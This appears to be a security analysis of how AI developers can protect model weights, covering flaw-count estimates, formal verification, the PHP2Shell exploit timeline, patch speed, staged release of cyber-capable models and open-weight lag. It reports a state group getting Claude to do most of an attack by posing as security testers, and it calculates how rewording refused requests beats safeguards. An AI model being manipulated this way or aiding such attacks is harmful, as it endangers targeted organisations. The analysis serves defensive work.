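Searching for flaws will eventually secure a program only if their number is limited and the search can find most of them. Mozilla has argued that the number is limited. One way to test this is to see how often separate searches find the same flaws. If they keep finding the same ones, there are probably few others that they could find.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. Suppose two independent scans find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and m of them are the same. The estimated total is

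(n₁ × n₂) / m

If two scans each find 60 flaws and 40 of the flaws are the same, the estimated total is 90. Together the scans have found 80, so about ten are left. If only 20 are the same, the estimated total is 180 and the scans have found 100, so about 80 are left.

The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is certainly false. Both scans find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, so more flaws will remain than the method estimates. A thief who uses a better or different model may find the flaws that the estimate leaves out.

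Studies from before AI found that different parties did not often find the same vulnerabilities. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and the vulnerabilities they used, and estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7 per cent of the vulnerabilities in such a collection within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,000 vulnerabilities in browsers and other widely used software, and concluded that a second party independently found 15 to 20 per cent of them within a year. The difference may come partly from the data, since a secret collection tends to keep the flaws that others have missed. At either rate, a thief who found a flaw could expect nobody else to find it for quite a while.

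Anthropic believes this has changed. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 the company would publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90. The old policy assumed slow repairs and little independent rediscovery, and Anthropic says "neither assumption holds today" (quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, 2026). The company reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate to compare with the older ones.

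Anthropic's ledger gives a rough idea of how often other people independently find the same flaws. It listed two findings as duplicates on 8 September and 1,670, or 23 per cent of all entries, on 2 November. VulnCheck thinks the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the flaw first. That probably explains some of the duplicates. Others may be flaws that Anthropic's own scans reported twice or that maintainers already knew about, so the rate of independent rediscovery could be well below 23 per cent.

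In the tests on logic bugs, the models were looking for 21 known bugs but also found 316 others in old versions of the same four projects. Maintainers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, but 127 appeared to be new. One of the projects was the database SQLite, among the most heavily tested programs in the world. Another AI verified the bugs, and not all of them are security flaws. Still, if well-tested programs have this many unknown bugs, an AI developer's less tested internal tools probably have more.

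Repeated scans also find bugs that earlier ones missed. Cloudflare reruns the part of its search that looks for gaps until it stops producing findings, but new runs still turn up bugs. The company refuses to estimate what share it misses, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real program. Later passes cost about half as much as the first, so rescanning the same code is affordable.

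When a developer's AI stops finding flaws in a program, there may still be flaws that a better model could find. Mythos 5.2, for example, found unfamiliar bugs that Opus 4.5 had missed. Nobody has yet published evidence that any large program has no flaws left for better models to find.

### Proving that a flaw is absent

Formal verification can, in principle, avoid this endless search. Engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what a program must or must not do, and then prove mathematically that the code meets it. For the program that sends text back, a specification might require that it never read past the end of a message, whatever length the sender claims. The proof would cover every possible message, not just the ones engineers had tested.

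A proof also makes an AI's work easier to check. A model's long argument may contain a subtle mistake that few engineers could find. But if the model writes the argument in a formal language, a separate program can check every step and reject the proof if any step is wrong. Engineers then have to trust only the checking program and the specification, and don't need to read the proof.

People have been able to prove security properties of software for decades, but the proofs took experts years, so companies seldom bothered. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a company that specialises in verification. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz,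 a Google project that continually tests open-source software by fuzzing.

Claude started from existing fuzzing tests, each of which calls one function in a library with many different inputs and watches for a crash. It turned each test into a specification that the function would not crash under stated conditions, then tried to prove it. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that the proofs covered 239 of these functions and totaled about 180 million lines, with a typical proof running to 600,000 lines. An independent tool called Rocq checked them. The proofs are about the compiled code, the instructions that a processor carries out, so a compiler mistake could not invalidate them.

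If the code had a bug, the proof could not succeed. Claude found hundreds of bugs this way that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of almost 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, a combination that ordinary fuzzing would be very unlikely to try. Claude also corrected bugs and then proved the new versions correct. A proof is a much stronger check on an AI's repair than a passing test, because it shows that no input can cause the same kind of failure.

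Anthropic acknowledges that the results are narrow. They cover only programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for a type of processor called RISC-V and running in a simulated version of Linux. A proof that a function can't crash also doesn't show that it does the right thing. For example, a program that never crashes could still give the weights to anyone who asked.

Someone still has to specify what the software should do. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that this is one reason verifying software is harder than proving theorems, and that verified programs can still behave in ways that let hackers in, because designers cannot foresee everything that happens in real use. To prove that a system follows even a simple-sounding rule, such as allowing only authorised staff to copy the weights, an engineer has to define exactly what counts as a copy, who is authorised, and what happens when someone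 leaves the company or an intruder takes over an employee's account.

An AI developer would do best to start by proving the correctness of small programs with simple rules. A good candidate is a program that enforces RAND's limit on outgoing data by letting at most 274 megabytes a day leave the network. It needs only a short specification, and a proof would cover flaws that no scan had found. The software for training a frontier model is much harder to verify because it runs on thousands of chips at once, uses drivers from outside suppliers and includes code that researchers change every day, so the developer will have to keep searching it for flaws and patching them.

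## Do patches arrive before exploits?

Using AI to find a software flaw protects a developer only once the patch is running on its own machines, and attackers may find and exploit the flaw before then. The best-documented recent case is PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. Researchers using AI found the flaws in August 2026. The patch came out on 21 October, four days after the first known attempt to exploit them.

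### PHP2Shell

The flaws found in PHP could let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem since 2024, but hadn't worked out how anyone could exploit it or how to fix it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). On 30 July the security company Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools, at the request of the PHP Foundation, which oversees the language. A Calif researcher found a way to exploit the problem on 11 August, and OpenAI's researchers found one the same day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, began a separate investigation on 19 August and reported its findings on 24 August, according to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*.

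The patch took about ten weeks. OpenAI says it required major changes to the core of PHP, and the Foundation had few people to make them. Its director is the only full-time employee, and 14 mostly part-time contractors do the rest of the work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). The maintainers gave the patch in confidence to Linux distributors and other companies that package PHP, so that everyone could release it at 14:00 UTC on 22 October.

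Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) summarises the Foundation's account of how news of the flaws leaked two days early. At about 15:00 on 20 October, people began sharing the flaws' catalogue numbers on forums and social media, without technical details, so the Foundation moved the release forward a day. That evening Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit, and copies spread after it deleted the original. At 7:41 the next morning Chainguard, one of the companies that had received the patch, released software containing it more than six hours before the agreed time. The Foundation complained that attackers could now study the patch while most users still couldn't install it.

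None of this explains the first attempt to exploit PHP2Shell, which Amazon recorded on 17 October on one of the decoy servers it runs to observe attackers. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes a statement in which Amazon says it is unclear how the attacker got the exploit. Someone may have leaked it, or the attacker may have found the flaws independently. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz had done so within two weeks of one another, so a fourth discovery is plausible, but there is no evidence that this attacker used AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that more attempts reached Amazon's decoys from about 2:00 on 21 October. That was also before Chainguard's release.

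The Foundation published the patch that afternoon. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and hundreds of thousands within two hours. The total soon reached millions. Britain's cybersecurity agency advised organisations that couldn't patch to take their systems offline. The Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Australia's signals intelligence agency took down the website carrying its advice on the flaws.

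For several days nobody could confirm that an attack had worked. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack but withdrew the claim on 22 October because it had found only scanning and failed attempts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. The first proof came on 24 October, when attackers ran commands 35 times on three decoy servers belonging to the researcher Adel Karimi. Origo's *Milliónyi weboldalt érinthet a veszély* (2026) notes that he had deliberately made them easy to attack. A second expert, Marcus Hutchins, confirmed the finding, according to Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*.

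Two days later the security firm Dream Research reported that attackers had taken full control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. They had combined PHP2Shell with a separate flaw in Linux. The security company Hacktron relays these findings, which Palo Alto's researchers say they checked. Dream Research saw signs that the attackers used AI tools, but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. Three weeks after the patch, ITPro had still counted only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly on firewalls whose administration pages anyone on the internet could reach.

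The patch therefore came four days after the first known attempt and three days before the first confirmed break-in. A website owner who installed it immediately was probably in time, although earlier break-ins may still be discovered.

Most attempts probably failed because the attackers sent nearly the same exploit to everyone. Hacktron explains that an exploit built for one server rarely works on the next, so the attacker has to adapt it to each target. In Hacktron's tests, frontier models did this within hours, while open-weight models failed. A criminal trying a million websites is unlikely to adapt the exploit to each one, but a state that wants one company's weights would adapt it to that company's servers. So the low success rate should reassure an AI developer less than it reassures the owner of an ordinary website.

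### How quickly exploits and patches arrive

Several serious problems, including PHP2Shell, became public within a week in October. The table below, based on Hacktron's account, covers the software flaws among them and an older GitLab flaw that attackers were using at the same time.

| Software | Patch published | First reported attack | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 21 October | 17 October | Attackers took over firewalls and decoy servers |
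| Brotli, a data-compression library | 21 October | 26 October | US officials list the flaw as exploited; few details are public |
| GitLab, a system for storing source code (older flaw) | 12 October | 20 October | US officials report continuing attacks |
| GitLab (newer flaw) | 21 October | None | None |
| Plex, a media server for the home | Early August | 17 October | Attackers installed programs that mine cryptocurrency |

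Only the PHP attackers are known to have started before the patch was released. Plex users had more than two months to install their patch, and the attacks began about a day after somebody published a description of the flaws. Slow patching was the main problem there, as in the LastPass breach.

Attackers were exploiting unpublished flaws well before the latest AI models. Techzine's *Citrix and Cisco attacks discovered via Amazon honeypot* reports that Amazon's decoys caught someone using unpublished flaws in Citrix and Cisco products in 2025. The time attackers need after a flaw becomes public seems to have shrunk, though the figures here are experienced people's estimates rather than measurements. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told AFP in an interview published as Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that it used to take a month or two for someone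 to publish a demonstration of an exploit, and another month or two for criminals' ready-made attack kits to include it. He says this now takes hours or days. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, largely agrees in a public statement reported in DonanımHaber's *PHP açıklarına yönelik saldırıların günler önce başladığı ortaya çıktı*, and thinks AI can reduce the time to minutes.

Installation was much slower. Hacktron reports that Wiz saw the number of vulnerable machines on the internet fall by about 67 per cent in the first week after the PHP patch. Yet nearly half of the affected organisations were still vulnerable, presumably because they had missed some of their machines.

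At that rate, only about 1 per cent of the machines would still have been vulnerable after four weeks. But on 19 November more than half of over 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched, according to data from the scanning company Censys cited in Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026). Part of the gap may be a counting error, because some distributors add a fix to an old version without changing its number, so a safe server can look vulnerable in an outside scan. Estimates of how many machines were exposed also vary widely, and Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* puts the number at only two to five million.

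The rest of the gap probably reflects a real difference between owners, some of whom patch within days while others take months or never patch. Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* reports an earlier Censys count of 34.4 million vulnerable installations on 23 October. If the two counts cover the same servers, owners patched nearly a third of them in two days, but at most another fifth in the following four weeks. Nearly 73 per cent of installations ran versions that the PHP project no longer supported, and their owners could not simply install the normal update.

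More patches arrived before many owners had dealt with the first. On 19 November, PHP 8.5.13 fixed 18 catalogued vulnerabilities and more than 100 other bugs, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. Daniel says that attackers have historically exploited 5 or 6 per cent of vulnerabilities. That would be about one of the 18, but an owner can't know in advance which one. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects findings like PHP2Shell "to increase sharply in the coming months". Maintainers elsewhere already seem to be behind, since they have patched few of Project Glasswing's findings.

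### An illustrative calculation

How much a developer gains by patching faster depends on how long it has before attackers catch up. Suppose its AI has found 50 vulnerabilities in the software it runs, and that attackers will find all 50 after a head start of L months. Half of the repairs are finished within a median time of m months, half of the rest within another m months, and so on. The chance that a given vulnerability is still open when the head start ends is then 2^(−L/m), and the expected number still open is

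50 × 2^(−L/m)

The numbers in the table below are all illustrative and use a head start of four months. In the last column, a thief has to get through five barriers, each with ten of the 50 vulnerabilities, and needs an open vulnerability at every one.

| Median repair time | Vulnerabilities still open | Chance that at least one is open | Chance of an open one at all five barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
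| 6 months | 31 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 months | 20 | Nearly 100% | 97% |
| 2 months | 12.5 | Nearly 100% | 75% |
| 1 month | 3 | 96% | 2% |
| 2 weeks | 0.1 | 11% | Nearly 0% |
| 1 week | 0.0003 | 0.03% | Nearly 0% |

If the thief needs only one vulnerability, cutting the median patching time from six months to one hardly helps. The developer has to get it down to a week or two. If the thief needs five in a row, most of the benefit comes from cutting the median from two months to one. Real attackers sometimes need more than one, as did those who combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw. A developer with several good barriers can therefore take longer to patch than one with a single barrier protecting its weights.

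Finding more vulnerabilities can undo these gains. Suppose a better model finds 100 vulnerabilities instead of 50, and the same engineers' median time to patch one rises from one month to two. At the end of the head start, 25 vulnerabilities will be unpatched instead of three.

The repair time also has to include writing the patch. Calif discovered PHP2Shell 67 days before the first known attempt to exploit it, but the maintainers were still working on the patch at that point, so website owners had nothing to install.

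The calculation assumes that repairs are independent, but a single cause can delay many at once. For example, a developer might forbid changes to its systems during a long training run. Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 1 in 16 chance that such a freeze leaves all 50 vulnerabilities open after four months, and that otherwise the engineers fix them all. The expected number still open is about three, the same as for independent repairs with a median time of one month. A thief who needs one vulnerability has a 6 per cent chance of finding one open, down from 96. But a thief who needs one at each of the five barriers also has a 6 per cent chance, up from 2. Shared delays weaken layered defences in particular. Shared software does too, since one flaw may then open several barriers.

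### The developer's own code and its suppliers' code

An average repair time can also hide a few very slow repairs. Suppose that 45 of the 50 vulnerabilities are in the developer's own code, where the median repair time is one week, and five are in suppliers' software, where it is six months. The median for all 50 is about eight days. After four months, the developer will almost certainly have repaired all of its own code, but about three of the vulnerabilities in suppliers' software will still be open, with a 99 per cent chance that at least one is.

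In October, GitLab patched the servers it operates for customers before it disclosed the newer flaw. Organisations that run GitLab on their own machines could only start patching after the disclosure. An AI developer can also patch its internal tools before any flaw is public, and it has no customers to tell afterwards.

Patches can take longer to arrive for software that contains other people's code, as the Brotli flaw shows. The library's maintainers published their fix on 21 October. Microsoft released updates for .NET, its platform for running programs, on 25 October. Amazon's cloud service expected to finish updating its affected systems on 30 and 31 October. A developer using all of these would have waited ten days for the last fix, even if it installed each one within the hour. These are large, competent suppliers, and smaller ones may well take longer.

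Customers often don't know that a product they use needs a patch. The administration page of Palo Alto firewalls runs on PHP, for example, though few people think of a firewall as a PHP server. By 28 October the Dutch cybersecurity agency was tracking 757 products that might contain the PHP flaws. It had confirmed 218 as vulnerable and 144 as fixed, and was still investigating 354. An AI developer using one of those 354 could not tell whether the product needed a patch.

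Installing an update doesn't always remove the flaw. Alpine Linux, a project that produces a version of Linux, runs its own copy of GitLab. It first upgraded to the wrong version, and attackers targeted it on 20 and 21 October. It then installed a newer version, but the flaw remained because GitLab's repair was in a modified copy of the programming language Ruby and Alpine used the standard one. Alpine found no evidence of a break-in but couldn't rule one out, so it rebuilt the system and replaced its passwords and secret keys. An AI developer that modifies its suppliers' software could make the same mistake, so it should test whether an update has removed the flaw instead of relying on the version number.

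A developer whose own AI finds a flaw in a supplier's product has the advantage of learning about it long before other customers do. OpenAI knew about the PHP problem ten weeks before the public did. It could have isolated or switched off any PHP servers it ran on the day it learned of the problem, without waiting for the patch, provided it knew where PHP was running.

### Ways to shorten the exposure window

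Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, urged security chiefs in October to ask their boards for help with "the basics" rather than AI. He thought they would have to hold on for about 18 months. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, quotes him with some suspicion, because AI companies can sell protection against dangers that their own products increase. But the basic measures don't require buying anything from an AI company, although each has drawbacks.

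Secret early notice gives suppliers time to prepare before attackers learn of a flaw. Linux distributors can adapt the patch to older versions, and security companies can write rules to block attacks. Akamai, an internet company that sells such protection, argues that the system works only if everyone told early keeps quiet. It blames companies that treat early access as a chance for publicity, and says that customers outside the group given early notice are then exposed for hours.

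A leak becomes more likely as more people are told. If each of 20 recipients has a 1 per cent chance of letting something slip, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one will. With 100 recipients, the chance is 63 per cent. Leaks can also happen without bad intentions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the forum user whose post helped to reveal PHP2Shell had heard from a contact that there was no embargo, and the contact had heard the same from somebody else.

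OpenAI has since proposed a five-stage plan in which maintainers gradually tell more recipients about a flaw before making it public. They would choose recipients by how many others each protects, how long each needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. Recipients would learn only what their job requires. OpenAI admits that even limited details can reveal a flaw, and it is still asking maintainers and others how long the secret period should last. An AI developer would have a fair claim to early notice for its own protection, but so would hospitals and power companies, and each added recipient makes a leak more likely.

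Automatic updates install patches as soon as they are released. On 17 October a researcher reported weak secret keys at eMudhra, a company that vouches for the identity of websites, and Google's Chrome browser blocked the affected keys within two hours. But a faulty update can spread just as fast. Daniel says most businesses used to test patches exhaustively, because they would accept no risk of breaking anything, but no longer have the time. Suppose a patch has a 1 per cent chance of causing a failure that costs $1 million, and an attack would cost $50 million. Even if a week of testing would catch every fault, it is worthwhile only if the delay raises the chance of an attack by less than 1 in 5,000.

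Attackers can also tamper with an update. On 21 October, the day of the PHP patch, intruders compromised a version of LiteLLM, an open-source tool for working with language models from different providers. That version was quarantined within hours. A company that waited a day before installing any update would have avoided it, but would have gone without the PHP patch while attackers made their first million attempts to exploit the flaw. A company could instead install urgent security patches at once and delay other updates, but someone would have to decide which patches are urgent.

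While a system's owner waits for a patch, a filter in front of the server can temporarily block requests that resemble a known attack. Filter rules are quick to write and easy to withdraw, but attackers can disguise their requests to get past them. Cloudflare observed attackers already doing this, according to Dmytro's *PHP2Shell*, a post for a hosting company. When Cloudflare issued an emergency rule for a Citrix flaw, it still urged customers to install the latest version (Cloudflare, *WAF Release*, 2026). A rule strict enough to stop most disguised attacks may also block honest users, which matters more for a public chatbot than for an internal tool with a few hundred users.

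Removing unneeded software and features protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. As a stopgap against one of the PHP2Shell flaws, PHP's *News Archive* (2026) recommended turning off a feature that tracks the progress of file uploads. Two days later the project announced another flaw, for which it had no patch until November. Anyone who had already turned the feature off was safe from it. Similarly, companies that had kept their firewalls' administration pages off the internet were much harder to attack through PHP2Shell, whether or not they had patched.

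The downside is mostly inconvenience. Websites lose a progress bar, administrators need a different way to reach the firewall, and someone has to check what else depends on a program before deleting it. AI could do much of that checking. A developer can remove more programs from the machines that hold its weights than from its other computers, because those machines need fewer, but its researchers will have to give up some of the tools they like to use on them.

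## Who has the capability first, and for how long?

In the earlier calculation, the developer had four months to repair its systems before attackers caught up. Developers create some of this head start by deciding who may use a new model. Most recent estimates put the head start at four to seven months, but it can end much sooner, for instance if someone steals the model.

### How developers make a head start

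A developer that trains a model with unusual hacking ability can hold it back from ordinary customers and first give it to organisations that maintain important software, so they can find and fix flaws in their programs. Later the developer sells everyone a version trained to refuse to help with attacks. It often adds classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Security professionals who prove their identity may get a version that blocks less.

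On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. It said it had no plans to make the model generally available and would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous one. In October it opened a three-tier programme that gives qualifying security professionals access to newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocks.

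OpenAI relied more on giving different customers different versions of a model. Its Daybreak programme for defenders has had two tiers since August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for defensive work. Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security research, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Business Today's *OpenAI makes GPT 5.6 cyber less restricted for trusted cybersecurity researchers* reports that users of GPT-5.6-Cyber must prove their identity and sign a legal statement that their work is authorised. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent of advanced cybersecurity requests, compared with 1.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards on.

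Just before it expanded Daybreak, OpenAI slowed work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra. It could not rule out that Astra could build working zero-day exploits of every severity and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. It released Astra about a month later, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. On 5 November, OpenAI announced another specialised model in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Only Red customers got it at first, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relays reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch. OpenAI claims that the new model beats Astra at most cyber tasks, even those Astra doesn't refuse.

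| Date in 2026 | Who got access | Model | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations chosen by Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | No general release |
| August | Approved OpenAI partners and researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol (Blue), GPT-5.6-Cyber (Red) | Identity checks and signed statements for GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Early September | OpenAI's customers more widely | GPT-6 Astra | Refuses some cyber requests |
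| 6 October | Security professionals whom Anthropic approves | Claude Mythos 5.1 and others | Three tiers of access |
| 5 November | Daybreak Red customers | GPT-6 Cyber | Extra identity checks and monitoring |

If a developer withholds a model completely, outsiders can't trick or copy it, but they also can't use it for harmless purposes, and the developer loses sales. Selling a version that refuses to help attackers avoids both problems as long as attackers can't get around the refusals. If each rewording of a forbidden request had an independent 1.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried 50 would have a 53 per cent chance of getting an answer. Refusals work much better when the developer monitors use, because it can see those 50 attempts and close the account.

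Governments may also get a model early. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that on 2 June President Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit models for government security testing up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft said 90 days. The article also relays a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos, and that the agency could use it to attack networks in countries such as China and Iran. If so, early access has gone to potential attackers as well as defenders.

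### How long the lead lasts

Researchers usually measure a head start by comparing closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models. Once an open-weight model matches an earlier closed model, anyone with enough computers can use the same abilities without the closed model's safeguards.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made such a comparison in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 tasks, some suited to a technically minded beginner and others to an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

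AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them, and the networks had no defenders. It also warns that open-weight models might take longer to match the large improvements that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought in April.

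The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise judged GLM-5.2 to be on a par with Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. It judged the model's overall ability to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged about two months less in hacking than in general ability.

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, concluded that attackers now had access to a model comparable to Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on a test of building exploits for Chrome, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could easily be due to chance.

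The research organisation Epoch AI found a longer lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry combined results into an index, on which GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August was January or February, before Mythos Preview.

| Open-weight model | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, separate cyber tasks | 4 months |
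| GLM-5.2 | AISI, attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, separate cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber ability | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues, against Mythos Preview | Under 5 months |

The difference between four months and seven matters to a developer repairing flaws. With a median repair time of one month, as in the earlier calculation, the developer would expect about three of its 50 vulnerabilities to still be open after four months, and 0.4 after seven.

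All these lags run from one release to another, but the developer's head start begins before release. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before it announced the model. Z.ai also had GLM-5.3 before anyone could download it, so a Chinese state agency with access to the company's computers could have started using it early too.

### The lead is longer for difficult attacks

An average over many tasks can hide how far behind open-weight models are at the hardest ones. At finding flaws, they are close to closed models. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, the academic test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of strong models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Hacktron ran eight models in its own harness on one web application and found that open-weight models trailed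 the best closed ones only narrowly.

Exploiting the flaws is harder. Hacktron gave five models a working PHP2Shell exploit and asked them to adapt it to a different server, set up for the test and isolated from the internet:

| Model | Type | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Closed | Succeeded in about 3½ hours | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Succeeded in about 6 hours | $131 |
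| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | Failed after 20 hours | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | Failed after 20 hours | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | Failed after almost 19 hours | $120 |

Hacktron thinks this gap may help to explain why so few PHP2Shell attacks succeeded, since criminals mostly have to use open-weight models. The evidence for the gap is one test on one server, run by a company that sells security services and works with OpenAI. Hacktron gives only one result per model. If each of the three open-weight models had a one in three chance of succeeding in a given run, all three would fail about 30 per cent of the time. Hacktron expects the gap to narrow.

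*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which GLM-5.3 proved more capable. The model attacked six successive versions of Firefox, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It succeeded every time, at about $1,000 per version. Preparing and testing the experiment cost more than $100,000, which would deter many criminals but not a state. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after the researchers had spent about as much.

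An AI developer's lead over attackers therefore depends on the kind of attack. The lead may be more than seven months if an attacker has to adapt a difficult exploit to an unfamiliar system, as in Hacktron's test. If a published fix shows the attacker what to target, the developer may have no lead at all.

### How the lead can end early

Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview from the public, but it couldn't stop other companies from training similar models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared the same month, and AISI ranks both models among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, by having it practise in controlled environments. It held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic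 require. After the two weeks, the model was available to everyone, which left too little time for most of the repairs described so far.

Distillation can speed up a rival's progress. In the campaign that Anthropic described, Moonshot accounted for more than 3.4 million exchanges, many of them about coding and using tools for long tasks, and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that staff at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was also distilled, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They have not proved it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

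Withholding a model protects it from distillation, because rivals can't collect its answers to train on. Releasing it but having it refuse questions about exploits protects it less well. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. A model that refuses every question about exploits will still answer millions about ordinary programming, and a rival can train on those answers and add practice in hacking later.

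Attackers can also use a closed model without stealing it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers got Claude to help by posing as employees of a security company who were testing its clients' defences. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. Some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

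In May 2026 Google reported what The Next Web calls the first known case of an attacker using AI to find a zero-day, a flaw no defender yet knows of, and then exploiting it. A criminal had used a leading model to get around two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, and had built a working exploit.

In such cases the attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight model, but the developer may catch them. Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 and closed its accounts. A spy who wants to steal Anthropic's weights would much prefer to plan the theft with a private copy of a model, because Anthropic might read any requests sent to Claude.

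### How one stolen model helps to steal the next

Theft of a model ends its developer's head start completely, because the thief then has the same model. Nobody can see what the thief does with it. If the model is good at finding vulnerabilities, the thief can also use it to steal its successor.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and uses it to search its own systems for flaws. It finds 50, which the engineers expect to repair by June. In February a spy obtains the weights by bribing an employee, without exploiting any software flaw. He then uses the stolen model to search the open-source programs and commercial products that the developer relies on, and by April he has found a few of the unrepaired flaws. In May the developer finishes a much better model. The spy gets in through one of those flaws and copies the new weights before the developer can use the new model to search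 for flaws.

Without the first theft, he would have had to wait for an equally good open-weight model. With a lag of four to seven months, one would have arrived between May and August, when most or all of the flaws would be gone.

How much this matters over several generations depends on how far one theft raises the chance of the next. Let p be the chance that the thief steals a new model without having its predecessor, and q the chance if he does have it. In the long run, the share of models that he steals is

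p / (1 − q + p)

With p at 10 per cent, the result is:

| Chance of stealing the next model after stealing the last | Share of models stolen in the long run |
|---|---|
| 10% (the stolen model is no help) | 10% |
| 40% | 14% |
| 80% | 33% |
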